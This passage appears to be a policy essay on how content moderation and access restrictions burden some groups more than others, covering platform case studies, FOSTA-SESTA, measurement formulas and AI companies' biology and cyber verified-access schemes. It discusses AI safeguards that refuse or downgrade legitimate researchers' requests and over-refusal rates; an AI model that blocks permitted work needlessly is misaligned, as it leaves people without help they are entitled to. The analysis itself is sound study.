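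The survey counted people who had lost at least one post, not the share of posts removed, so people who post more are more likely to be counted. Suppose a platform wrongly removes one post in 1,000, whoever wrote it. Someone who posts 300 times a year has a 26% chance of losing at least one, and someone who posts 615 times has a 46% chance. These match the survey's figures for cisgender and trans people respectively, so a roughly twofold difference in posting could produce the whole gap. Posting frequency is a weaker explanation for the differences in what people lost.

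The evidence is stronger for the conservative half of the finding. Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed Twitter users who had shared a hashtag supporting Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the Trump supporters 4.4 times as often, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced much of the gap in suspensions.

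The closest thing to a verified record for trans users is a case involving two Instagram posts. Hindi (2024) of the University of Michigan describes how Instagram removed the posts, which showed trans users without shirts. In 2022, the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, asked for public comments on the case. Meta admitted the removals were mistakes once the Board took up the case. This proves that the error occurs but not how often.

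### Meta in Israel and Palestine, May 2021

After the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, the Oversight Board asked Meta to have an independent body check whether it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired BSR, a business consultancy, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users, analysed enforcement data in both languages and read individual cases. BSR calls overblocking, including mistaken penalties on accounts, "over-enforcement" and underblocking "under-enforcement".

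BSR found more over-enforcement per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic without a user's report, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifier made more errors on the Palestinian dialect because its training data came from human reviewers who often didn't know it well. Reviewers of Hebrew were usually fluent and familiar with the context, but Meta had lost some of them in the weeks before the crisis. During the crisis, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

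One error shows how little checking there was. A contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a blocklist while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram and Facebook then hid search results for the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, while Israeli police were clashing with worshippers there.

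Even a perfectly accurate system would have restricted Palestinians more than Israelis. Meta forbids praise of organisations it designates as dangerous, partly because of US counter-terrorism law, and Hamas governed Gaza. The rule made no exception for praising such a group's work in government, so a Gazan who thanked the local administration for repairing a road risked having the post removed, while an Israeli could praise a minister for the same thing. Penalties under this rule were among Meta's harshest. BSR found no sign of intentional bias but identified several instances of what it called unintentional bias, essentially disparate impact.

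The evidence about Hebrew is weaker. Meta had no measure of under-enforcement, so BSR inferred it from internal interviews, the missing classifier and the loss of staff. BSR also found some wrongful removals in Hebrew and some incitement in Arabic that stayed online. It had no data on how much rule-breaking content each language contained, which limits the comparison. If both languages had the same number of users and one in ten removals was wrong in each, but Arabic had three times as many rule-breaking posts, Arabic speakers would face about three times as many wrongful removals per user with no difference in accuracy. BSR published no error rates that could rule this out, because it judged Meta's data unfit for detailed disclosure.

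Meta agreed to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, was still assessing six, and declined one, according to Lawfare. Complaints continued in the next war. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Instagram or Facebook removed or otherwise restricted content, and classed the content in 1,049 of them as peaceful support for Palestine. Because it had asked the public to send in examples, the count is strong evidence that many such restrictions happened, but it doesn't show what share of all restrictions they made up.

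### Languages with few moderators

Similar problems affect many languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, compares content moderation in the Arabic dialects of North Africa, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, an Indigenous language group of the Andes with about ten million speakers. It draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users and interviews with moderators, company staff and activists. Companies often assign moderators content from across a region, regardless of which dialect the moderators speak. CDT's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) covers Kenya and Tanzania.

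Elswah (2024) surveyed 111 people in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*. About 41% had lost a post or had one restricted. Respondents also complained that platforms left up posts that broke the rules. Some 74% had reported such a post, and about half of those were dissatisfied with the response. Some had organised mass reporting to get posts they considered harassment removed, a tactic that others can use against harmless accounts.

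Most people who had a post removed blamed politics, and only seven thought the platform had failed to understand their language. BSR, which had internal access to Meta, considered language a likely cause. Users can accurately report that a post disappeared, but they have little way of knowing why.

Some Quechua speakers told CDT's researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to moderate it. This spares them wrongful removals, but they also get no help if someone abuses them in Quechua. Filters showed a similar pattern in controlled tests, where they wrongly flagged Hindi least often but missed most of the hate in it.

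Elswah and colleagues found an advantage in uniform rules too. Most US companies apply one policy worldwide, which ignores local meanings but makes it easier to resist government interference. TikTok adapts its rules on cultural matters to each region, which can work against users who challenge local norms that violate their rights. A gay user in a conservative country may be safer under a clumsy global rule. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, keeps its rules the same but gives moderators content in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but the researchers doubted that a much larger platform could easily copy this approach.

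### Exceptions for prominent users

Meta makes exceptions to its common procedure for listed users under a programme called *cross-check*. When Meta's systems identify a listed user's post as breaking the rules, it stays online until more people have reviewed it, whereas other users' posts usually come down at once. The Wall Street Journal revealed the extent of the programme in 2021, and the Oversight Board examined it at Meta's request in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022).

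Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Its list protected some journalists and community leaders, but also "business partners" such as celebrities and large companies. The Board found that Meta had clear criteria for adding business partners and government leaders, but a much less clear route for journalists and civil society groups. Listed users' posts also went to reviewers who could apply every exception in Meta's rules, while ordinary users' posts rarely did.

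Other people bore the burden of this protection. A decision took more than five days on average, and the post stayed visible until then, so anyone it attacked had to put up with it for that long. In the US the average was about 12 days, and one case took 222 days, according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. Meta could not show the Board that extra review made its decisions more accurate.

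Cross-check is an argument for a uniform rule, since Meta used its discretion mainly to help people who were already powerful. It also shows that a platform can give some removals a second look when it wants to. The Board recommended letting eligible users apply for the protection. Meta refused, saying that bad actors would game an open application process, but agreed to work with civil society groups to find candidates and to separate human-rights cases from business ones where possible.

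### FOSTA-SESTA and sex workers

The US law FOSTA-SESTA, which took effect on 11 April 2018, removed part of platforms' legal immunity for what their users post and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Its target was sex trafficking, which means forcing or deceiving adults into commercial sex, or involving children in it by any means. Supporters argued that the law would help police pursue the websites traffickers used, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

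Platforms went further than the law required. Craigslist closed its entire US personals section within days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Sex workers had used such sites to find clients indoors, screen them and warn one another about dangerous ones.

*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) reports a survey that sex workers designed and ran, with 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street and had little access to technology. Most were worse off financially, and they found it harder to screen clients and reach other sex workers. About a third of the online group reported more violence from clients. The participants were volunteers recruited by an organisation that opposed the law, and they compared their lives before and after it from memory. The survey is good evidence of the kinds of harm sex workers suffered, but it can't reliably show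 how common those harms were.

It is also hard to blame the law alone, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex, five days before the law took effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that nobody could separate the effects of the two events. Blunt and Wolf asked about both together in their survey. The claim that the harm fell on sex workers is therefore better supported than the claim that FOSTA-SESTA caused all of it.

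The benefits are also hard to find. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once, and no victim had won damages under it. Many sites had moved abroad, where US investigators have more trouble getting evidence. The FBI reported that it had become much less able to identify victims and traffickers since the seizure of Backpage, which had generally answered legal requests. If so, the measures also harmed some of the people they were meant to protect.

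The law's defenders have several replies. Justice Department officials told GAO that prosecutors already had other statutes that worked. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that calling the law of little use "may be premature" after only three years. Ann Wagner, who sponsored the House bill, said in 2018 that it had cut online advertising for trafficking by 90%, but Washington Post fact-checkers found that sex advertising had recovered to about three-quarters of its earlier volume by August. Defenders can also argue that the law may deter people from opening sites like Backpage, an effect that a count of prosecutions can't measure. Testing this would require an estimate of trafficking itself, and advertisements are a poor substitute because most don't reveal whether anyone is being coerced.

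In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the law but read it narrowly, as covering aiding and abetting prostitution but not discussing it or giving safety advice. Platforms that had removed such advice had therefore gone further than the law required. This is a predictable response to a vague rule with heavy penalties, because a company risks prosecution if it leaves a post up and loses very little if it takes down a harmless one.

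### When platforms loosen their rules

Even if strict rules burden marginalized users most, loosening them may not help those users. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, the company cut many of its moderation staff and restored banned accounts. Hickey and colleagues (2025) found in *X under Musk's leadership* that the weekly rate of hate speech in English posts was about 50% higher until at least May 2023 than in the months before the purchase. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all increased, and likes on hateful posts doubled.

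The rise began shortly before the sale, and Hickey and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular policy. Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third. A platform can reduce views of hateful posts by hiding them, even as more are posted, but likes on them doubled, so it is unlikely that far fewer people were seeing them. Neither measure shows who left the platform or stopped posting because of abuse.

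An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. For *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), Jiménez-Durán reported a random selection of hateful posts to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote the posts were no less active afterwards, but the users they had attacked became more active. Here the restriction put little burden on the people it restricted and helped the people it was meant to protect to speak.

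Moderation may also protect people offline. Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied a German law that from 2018 threatened platforms with large fines for leaving up illegal hate speech. Posts about refugees became less inflammatory. Hate crimes against refugees fell more in places where more people followed the far right on social media, by about 1% for each standard deviation increase in that following. The effect is small, but these are physical attacks, which refugees cannot avoid by leaving social media.

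In January 2025, Meta ended professional fact-checking in the US, cut back automated searches for less serious violations, and changed its hate-speech policy to let users call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old systems made too many mistakes. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook.

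For someone who sees 300 posts a day, that rise means about 11 more bullying posts a year. The increase was probably uneven, and if all of it reached only a tenth of users, each of them would see about 110 more. Meta published neither figure by group. Its hate speech statistics don't help either, because they count only violations of the current rules, which no longer classify a post calling trans people mentally ill as hate speech.

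For *Make Meta Safe*, published in June 2025, the campaign organisations UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out asked about 7,000 users in 86 countries what had changed. Of these users, 92% felt less protected from harmful content, 77% felt less safe expressing themselves, and about a quarter said they had been direct targets of hate or harassment. The survey focused on people likely to be targets, such as LGBTQ people, women and people of colour. The sample was not random, and the organisations were campaigning against the changes, so the percentages are probably too high for these groups as a whole. The headline figures also combine the groups, so readers cannot tell from them whether Black users, for example, fared worse than white women.

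UltraViolet and GLAAD had already helped commission a better-designed survey from YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 1,235 US social media users and extra samples of LGBTQ people, women and people of colour. Repeating it would show which groups' experiences had changed.

Any additional abuse would very probably fall more heavily on people who already receive more of it. In a representative 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 68% of lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) adults in the US said they had experienced online harassment, compared with 39% of straight adults. If looser rules raised both rates by a tenth, about seven more in every 100 LGB adults would experience harassment, and about four more in every 100 straight adults.

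People in these groups also want somewhat more moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared different people's judgements of the same comments. The probability of wanting a comment removed was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) participants, against 31% for those who were not LGB. The last gap is small, and LGB participants still wanted most of the comments left up. But a platform that relies on the average user's judgement will remove slightly less than these groups would choose. Meta is replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The Oversight Board warned in 2026 that introducing the notes everywhere could cause harm in conflict zones and repressive countries, according to Tech Policy Press.

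Strict and loose moderation can both harm the same people most, largely because platforms restrict several kinds of content at once. The trans users in Haimson and colleagues' survey lost posts mainly under rules on nudity and sexual content. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, which had protected trans users, but did little about the rules that had led to wrongful removals of their posts. In January 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that Instagram had for months hidden posts with hashtags such as #lesbian and #trans from teenagers' searches, under a filter for sexually suggestive content. Meta called this a mistake and reversed it. A trans teenager could have seen more abuse and fewer friendly posts on the same platform in the same month.

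### The figures companies keep private

Companies can measure these effects, though they say little about them. Haimson and colleagues recount press reports that in 2019 Facebook researchers tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that Black users would be 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

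Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to explain each removal and send the explanation to a public database, which now holds billions of entries. Each entry gives the type of rule applied and whether software made the decision, but contains no personal data. Researchers can count how many posts a platform removed as sexual content, but they cannot tell whose posts they were, or how many were educational material, art or trans people's holiday photographs.

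## How to measure unequal cost before a restriction is adopted

A company or government planning a restriction can estimate in advance what it will cost each group. A first estimate needs four quantities:

average cost per eligible person = *n* × *b* × *f* × *l*

Here *n* is the share of the group who need what the rule restricts, *b* is the chance that the system wrongly blocks one of them, *f* is the chance that the fallback then fails, and *l* is what a person loses when left without access.

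Surveys can supply *n*. For a chatbot that refuses to discuss domestic abuse, for example, official figures already show that disabled women in England and Wales experience such abuse more than twice as often as other women. A trial can supply *b* if the testers know which participants are eligible. To find *f*, the testers have to follow the people the system stopped until they get in or give up, because a fallback doesn't work if most people abandon it halfway.

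The loss is the hardest to measure. Economists often value a free service by asking how much money people would want to give it up. Poor people tend to accept less because money matters more to them, so this method understates their loss. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising policies, suggests a correction that counts a pound as worth about two and a half times as much to someone on half the median income as to someone on the median. Researchers can also avoid money altogether and count the friends a person loses touch with, or the days it takes to find a substitute.

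The protection needs its own formula:

harm prevented per person at risk = *r* × *c* × *e*

In this formula, *r* is the yearly risk without the restriction, *c* is the share of people at risk whom the restriction reaches, and *e* is the fraction of the risk that it removes for them. Reporting the two results side by side is better than subtracting one from the other, because the costs and the protection often go to different people.

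### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A service for adults introduces an age check, and every adult in both groups needs the service equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults the check wrongly flags | 36,000 (4%) | 8,000 (8%) |
| Flagged adults for whom the fallback fails | 5% | 30% |
| Lockouts | 1,800 (0.2%) | 2,400 (2.4%) |
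| Adults who get in | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The check's error rate is twice as high for group B as for other adults, but after the fallback, members of B are 12 times as likely to be locked out. Group B makes up a tenth of the adults but 57% of the lockouts. If losing the service also harms a member of B twice as much as it harms anyone else, the average harm to members of B is 24 times as high.

The check still meets the four-fifths rule, because group B's pass rate is 98% of group A's. The ratio of lockout rates reflects the effect of the fallback, which would be left out of a comparison of average errors in years like the Australian trial's.

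Now suppose that 90,000 minors in A and 10,000 in B also try to use the service each year. Without the check, 2% of those in A and 6% of those in B suffer serious harm from the service. The check stops 80% of minors in each group and halves the risk for those it stops.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the check | 2% | 6% |
| Yearly risk with the check | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Cases prevented | 720 | 240 |
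| Lockouts per case prevented | 2.5 | 10 |

Each minor in group B gains three times as much from the rule as a minor in group A, but an adult in B is twelve times as likely as an adult in A to lose the service. The rule therefore both protects and burdens group B most, but the people it protects are minors and those it burdens are adults. A 40-year-old in B without a passport gains nothing when the check protects a 14-year-old, unless the two are related.

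Defenders of the rule can reply that minors grow up. A child in B who would use the service from 13 to 17 avoids 0.12 cases of harm on average over those five years, then has a 2.4% risk of being locked out as an adult. Many people would choose that exchange if the harm were serious. However, today's adults in B never had the choice, and an adult whom the software misclassifies may fail the same check at other services too. The decision also depends on how bad the harm and the lockout are. Ten lockouts may be acceptable to prevent a suicide attempt, but hardly to prevent a few nights of lost sleep.

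### How many people a test needs

A trial has to be large enough to find a gap if there is one. If the true error rates in two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation is:

people needed per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. Detecting a difference between 4% and 8% takes about 550 people in each group, and detecting a difference between 4% and 6% takes about 1,860.

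Testing many groups further increases the number of people needed in each. A team that makes ten comparisons at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison brings that chance back to 5%, but the team then needs about 930 people per group to tell 4% from 8%.

Small tests can still be useful if the result is extreme. If a check fails six of 15 people with a facial difference, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from roughly 20% to 64%. That estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is five times group A's rate, which is reason enough to fix the software. A reassuring result from a small test is much weaker evidence, because even if nobody fails among 30 people, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

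A random sample of 1,100 adults from the worked example would include only about 110 from group B, and getting 550 would take a random sample of about 5,500. It is cheaper to *oversample*, which means deliberately recruiting more of a small group than its share of the population. Researchers then have to weight each group's results by its population share. With 550 people from each group, the unweighted average error rate is 6%, but the rate across all the service's adults is 4.4%.

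The official study of Australia's age limit shows the uses and limits of oversampling. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), recruiters aimed for at least 240 First Nations children and found 357, or 9% of the sample compared with 6% of the population. They set no targets for disabled or LGBTIQ+ children and expected a natural mix. Parents described only 25 of the 4,121 children as anything other than cisgender, a count that would miss trans children who had not told a parent.

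The eSafety Commissioner expects its study to lose about half its families at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 for the last one. If each group's share of the sample stays the same, that leaves 40 to 50 First Nations children and about three children who are not cisgender. To compare groups two years after a restriction starts, researchers therefore have to choose a first sample that will leave enough people in each group at the last survey. The Commissioner also acknowledges that online panels tend to miss children in care, refugee families and very remote households. It plans to consult organisations that represent such groups in the second year, which can reveal problems but not how common they are.

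Fallbacks are easier to test, because the gaps between groups may be much larger. About 40 people per group would be enough to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 30%. It is harder to find people the check has flagged, since finding 40 of them in group A would require 1,000 recruits. Testers could save money by sending everyone through the fallback, flagged or not.

That shortcut can mislead if the same people struggle with both steps. Suppose half of group B has old, poor-quality phones. The check flags 12% of that half, and the fallback fails for 60% of those flagged. It flags 4% of the other half, and the fallback works for all of those flagged. The group's averages are still 8% and 30%, and multiplying them gives a lockout rate of 2.4%, but the real rate is 3.6%. Testers who use the shortcut should confirm the estimate on a smaller number of people whom the check actually flagged.

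### Measuring identity without collecting it

Volunteers can describe themselves to an outside team, so that they can take part in a trial without the service learning who belongs to which group. Similarly, when families in the official Australian study agree to let researchers link their school or health records, a survey company stores the details needed for the link separately from the families' answers. The regulator receives the data without names.

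Some people still drop out at each further request for data. Researchers invited 3,036 families in that study to have a child's phone use tracked. Of these, 940 agreed, 318 installed the app and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. The families who stay may be those with the least to hide, so tracking can improve accuracy but make the sample less representative.

Researchers can also ask about a sensitive trait without learning who has it. In *randomised response*, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully. If the service in the worked example asks everyone it locks out whether they belong to group B, about 78.6% will say yes. That includes the 50% who tossed heads and the 28.6% who tossed tails and belong to B. Doubling 78.6% and subtracting 100% gives B's share of the lockouts, 57%. If the service asked all adults the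 same question, 55% would say yes, which means that B makes up 10% of them.

Any yes could be due to the coin, so a yes doesn't reveal a person's true answer. Estimating that 10% this way takes about 11 times as many respondents as asking directly to get the same precision, so the method suits a service with a million users better than a small trial. It also assumes that people follow the instructions, and some who distrust the service will say no whatever the coin shows.

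Chatbot testers can vary a signal of identity without knowing who the real user is. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests under different first names, and used a language model to look for differences so that people did not have to read private conversations. This method uses real requests, which persona tests usually lack, but it covers only traits that a name suggests, and a name reveals little about disability or poverty.

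For poverty, a rough measure may be enough. A service could compare lockout rates between richer and poorer areas without asking anyone's income. Some poor people live in rich areas, so the gap in lockout rates between poor and rich individuals is probably larger than the gap between areas.

### Comparing designs on the same formula

Once a service has these numbers, it can compare ways of enforcing a rule before choosing one. The table applies four designs to the worked example. Costs are measured in full lockouts, so ten people who each lose 30% of the service's value count as three. As before, all the figures are invented.

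| Design | What changes | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cases prevented in A | Cases prevented in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform block | Nothing | 1,800 | 2,400 | 720 | 240 |
| Better fallback | It fails 10% of flagged adults in B instead of 30%, but the check stops 78% of minors instead of 80% | 1,800 | 800 | 702 | 234 |
| Milder response | People who fail both steps get a limited version worth 70% of the full one, which removes 40% of the risk instead of half | 540 | 720 | 576 | 192 |
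| Age tiers | Only one feature is for adults. It causes 75% of the harm, and 30% of adults in A and 50% in B use it. Losing it costs half as much as losing the service | 270 | 600 | 540 | 180 |

The better fallback removes two-thirds of the cost to B and still prevents 936 of the 960 cases. It also does more for B than fairer software would. B would have 1,200 lockouts if the check flagged only 4% of its adults, as it does in A, but 400 if the fallback failed only 5% of its flagged adults, as it does in A. Services seem to have given less attention to the fallback than to the accuracy of face scans. In the Australian trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme found that few providers gave clear guidance on when a service should send someone to an ID check.

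The milder response and the age tiers burden both groups less, but they protect fewer minors. Age tiers cut B's burden by three-quarters but widen the relative gap. An adult in B is now 20 times as likely as one in A to bear a burden, because more people in B use the restricted feature. A service that tried only to shrink this ratio would reject age tiers, even though they leave adults in both groups better off than the uniform block does.

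Tiers also misclassify some people near each age limit. With a minimum age of 13, the face scans in the Australian trial wrongly rejected nearly a quarter of 13-year-olds. A service with limits at 13, 16 and 18 will make such mistakes at all three, though each mistake does less harm than a ban would.

Anthropic's handling of biology questions is a real example of a milder response than refusal. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, an older model that knows less about biology, instead of refusing it. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer questions to Opus 5.

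In the formula, this design makes *l* small for most people. A pupil revising photosynthesis loses almost nothing by getting the older model. Even so, The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that some users had sessions stop mid-task. Professional researchers lose much more, because Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older model. The 85% covers all users, so it doesn't show whether patients, pupils or scientists benefited most.

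### Verified access for security and biology researchers

AI companies have begun to offer those researchers *verified access*. The rule stays in place for the public but is relaxed for people who prove who they are and why they need the answers. Because verified access is a fallback for topic refusals, the important quantity is the chance that a researcher fails to qualify.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals may apply for it. The upper two cover simulated attacks on an organisation's systems and are open only to organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak is similarly divided into Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites vetted organisations to apply for fewer restrictions on its ordinary models, and its *GPT-Rosalind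 for life sciences research* describes access to a specialised model.

| Scheme | Can individuals apply? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security, lowest tier | Yes | Paid plan, government photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
| Anthropic, security, upper tiers | No | Business or developer account, proof of relevant work, strict account security |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Yes, from age 18 | Paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
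| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | No | Approved business |
| OpenAI, biology on ordinary models | No | Proof of identity and affiliation, research that fits the institution's mission |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | No | Business agreement with OpenAI, or a laboratory at a US university |

Several kinds of legitimate user fail these conditions. A volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to pay for a plan or a security key. Someone without a government photo ID cannot get even the lowest tier as an individual. A 17-year-old cannot get Daybreak, and neither can someone in a region where OpenAI does not offer it. A biologist without an institution cannot apply for OpenAI's biology schemes.

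A university laboratory in the US can apply for an academic plan with free places, while one in Kenya needs a commercial agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in September that the model was available globally, but only to eligible organisations. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani campaign group, asks in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who decides which users are legitimate and how researchers outside Western institutions will get fair treatment.

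Verification mistakes add to the problem. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being rejected after passing the ID check. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's rules, which don't let support staff overturn a failed verification. OpenAI also apologised for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' access and ask them to reapply. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days.

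The loss is smaller than the list of conditions suggests. According to Anthropic, anyone can use its general models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The controls also protect people who cannot qualify. If they make an engineered pandemic less likely, countries with weak hospitals may benefit most. Some of the conditions also guard against account theft, since a thief who took over a verified account would get the same powers as its owner.

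Verified access can reduce the total burden of a restriction while making it less equal. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer certain questions for anyone, and 10,000 researchers at well-known institutions and 2,000 elsewhere need the answers. A verification scheme then approves 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. The number of blocked researchers drops from 12,000 to 1,700, but the second group's share of them rises from 17% to 71%. Nobody has less access than before, so it would be odd to reject the scheme for this inequality alone. However, researchers compete for grants and discoveries, and the 1,200 in the second group who are still blocked now have rivals with better tools.

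The remedy is to widen the routes to approval. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes four levels of checks that match the risk of the tool. The least risky tools need no checks. The second level requires an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution, the third requires firmer proof of identity and of scientific work, and the highest requires evidence of a specific project.

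Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such tests favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The experts they interviewed suggested flexible criteria and a human reviewer in place of automatic checks. Reviewers can be biased too, as the studies of job applications showed, so a company would have to compare their decisions across groups. Another proposal, which avoids more of the problem, is to let users reach a tool only through the developer's servers. The developer can then monitor what they do and so admit people with weaker credentials. But one interviewee warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding because of their research interests.

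Companies already know each applicant's country and whether the applicant is an individual or an organisation, so they could publish approval rates for each group to show any gap. These rates would leave out people who read the conditions and never applied, and finding those people would require a survey of researchers.

### What existing assessments require

British public bodies already have to consider unequal effects before they act. Under the *public sector equality duty* in the Equality Act 2010, they must have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. The courts expect them to do this rigorously, though the duty does not require a particular outcome.

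The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. South Wales Police had scanned crowds with facial recognition without finding out whether the software made more mistakes on women or ethnic minorities, and Bridges did not have to prove that it did. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this might be understandable but ruled that it did not excuse the police from checking.

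The duty covers Ofcom and the ministers preparing the ban on under-16s, but not the private platforms that will run the checks. Ofcom publishes an equality assessment with its major online safety rules. Its guidance requires age checks to be accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and asks services to train and test any AI on data that reflect the people who will use it. Ofcom chose not to set a numerical standard, so the service in the worked example could show that it had tested its software on both groups and still lock out one group twelve times as often. A requirement to report lockouts after the fallback would close that gap in the rules.

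The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of harmful content reaching children. When they choose safety measures, they must consider users' freedom of expression and privacy, and the largest services must assess how those measures affect both. The Act does not require platforms to estimate which groups will lose access.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks that include discrimination. They must do this at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The assessments must also consider the effects of the platforms' own moderation systems. When platforms choose a remedy, they must consider its effect on people's rights, which should include the burden a safety measure imposes. Outside auditors then check compliance.

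The law sets no method for these assessments and does not require error rates by group. Its closest requirement is that the largest platforms publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. These would reveal a filter that worked badly in Maltese, but not one that worked badly in Arabic or Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak.

AI companies use their own documents to decide when a model is safe to release, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The companies name dangerous capabilities, test each model for them, add safeguards when a model passes a threshold, and then try to break those safeguards. None of the three documents requires a company to break down wrongly blocked users by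 group before releasing a model.

This omission is understandable for the worst risks, where a single failure could kill many people. But the companies have noticed the burden. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Developers commonly publish how often a new model refuses harmless requests. They could split that figure by topic and language using their existing test prompts, and swap the names in those prompts to split it by identity.

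### Staged rollout, appeals and review dates

Volunteers in a trial know they are being watched, so the first weeks of real use will produce surprises. A service can limit the damage by first switching on a restriction for a random share of accounts. In the worked example, 5% of accounts would include 45,000 adults in group A and 5,000 in group B, with about 90 and 120 lockouts. That is enough to estimate B's lockout rate at between about 2.0% and 2.8%. The service should decide beforehand what rate would make it pause, because a company that has already spent money on a system will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

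The same pilot would be too small to measure protection in B. It would include only 500 minors from B, and detecting a fall in yearly risk from 6% to 3.6% requires about 1,240 minors with the check and 1,240 without it. The service would have to include about an eighth of all accounts in the pilot and wait a year. Costs therefore tend to appear sooner than benefits, so a company or regulator that judges a restriction by its first month will usually judge it too harshly.

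Choosing the first users at random makes the comparison fair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a different kind of staged release, in which a small group of selected organisations got the company's most capable models in April and others followed in August. That approach limits misuse, but it can't show how the restrictions affect people the company did not select.

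Laws usually take effect for everyone on the same day, which is why the official study of Australia's ban has no comparison group. A government could create one by having platforms check existing accounts in a random order over several months. Some children would keep their accounts a little longer than others, which would be slightly unfair, but the evidence would be much better.

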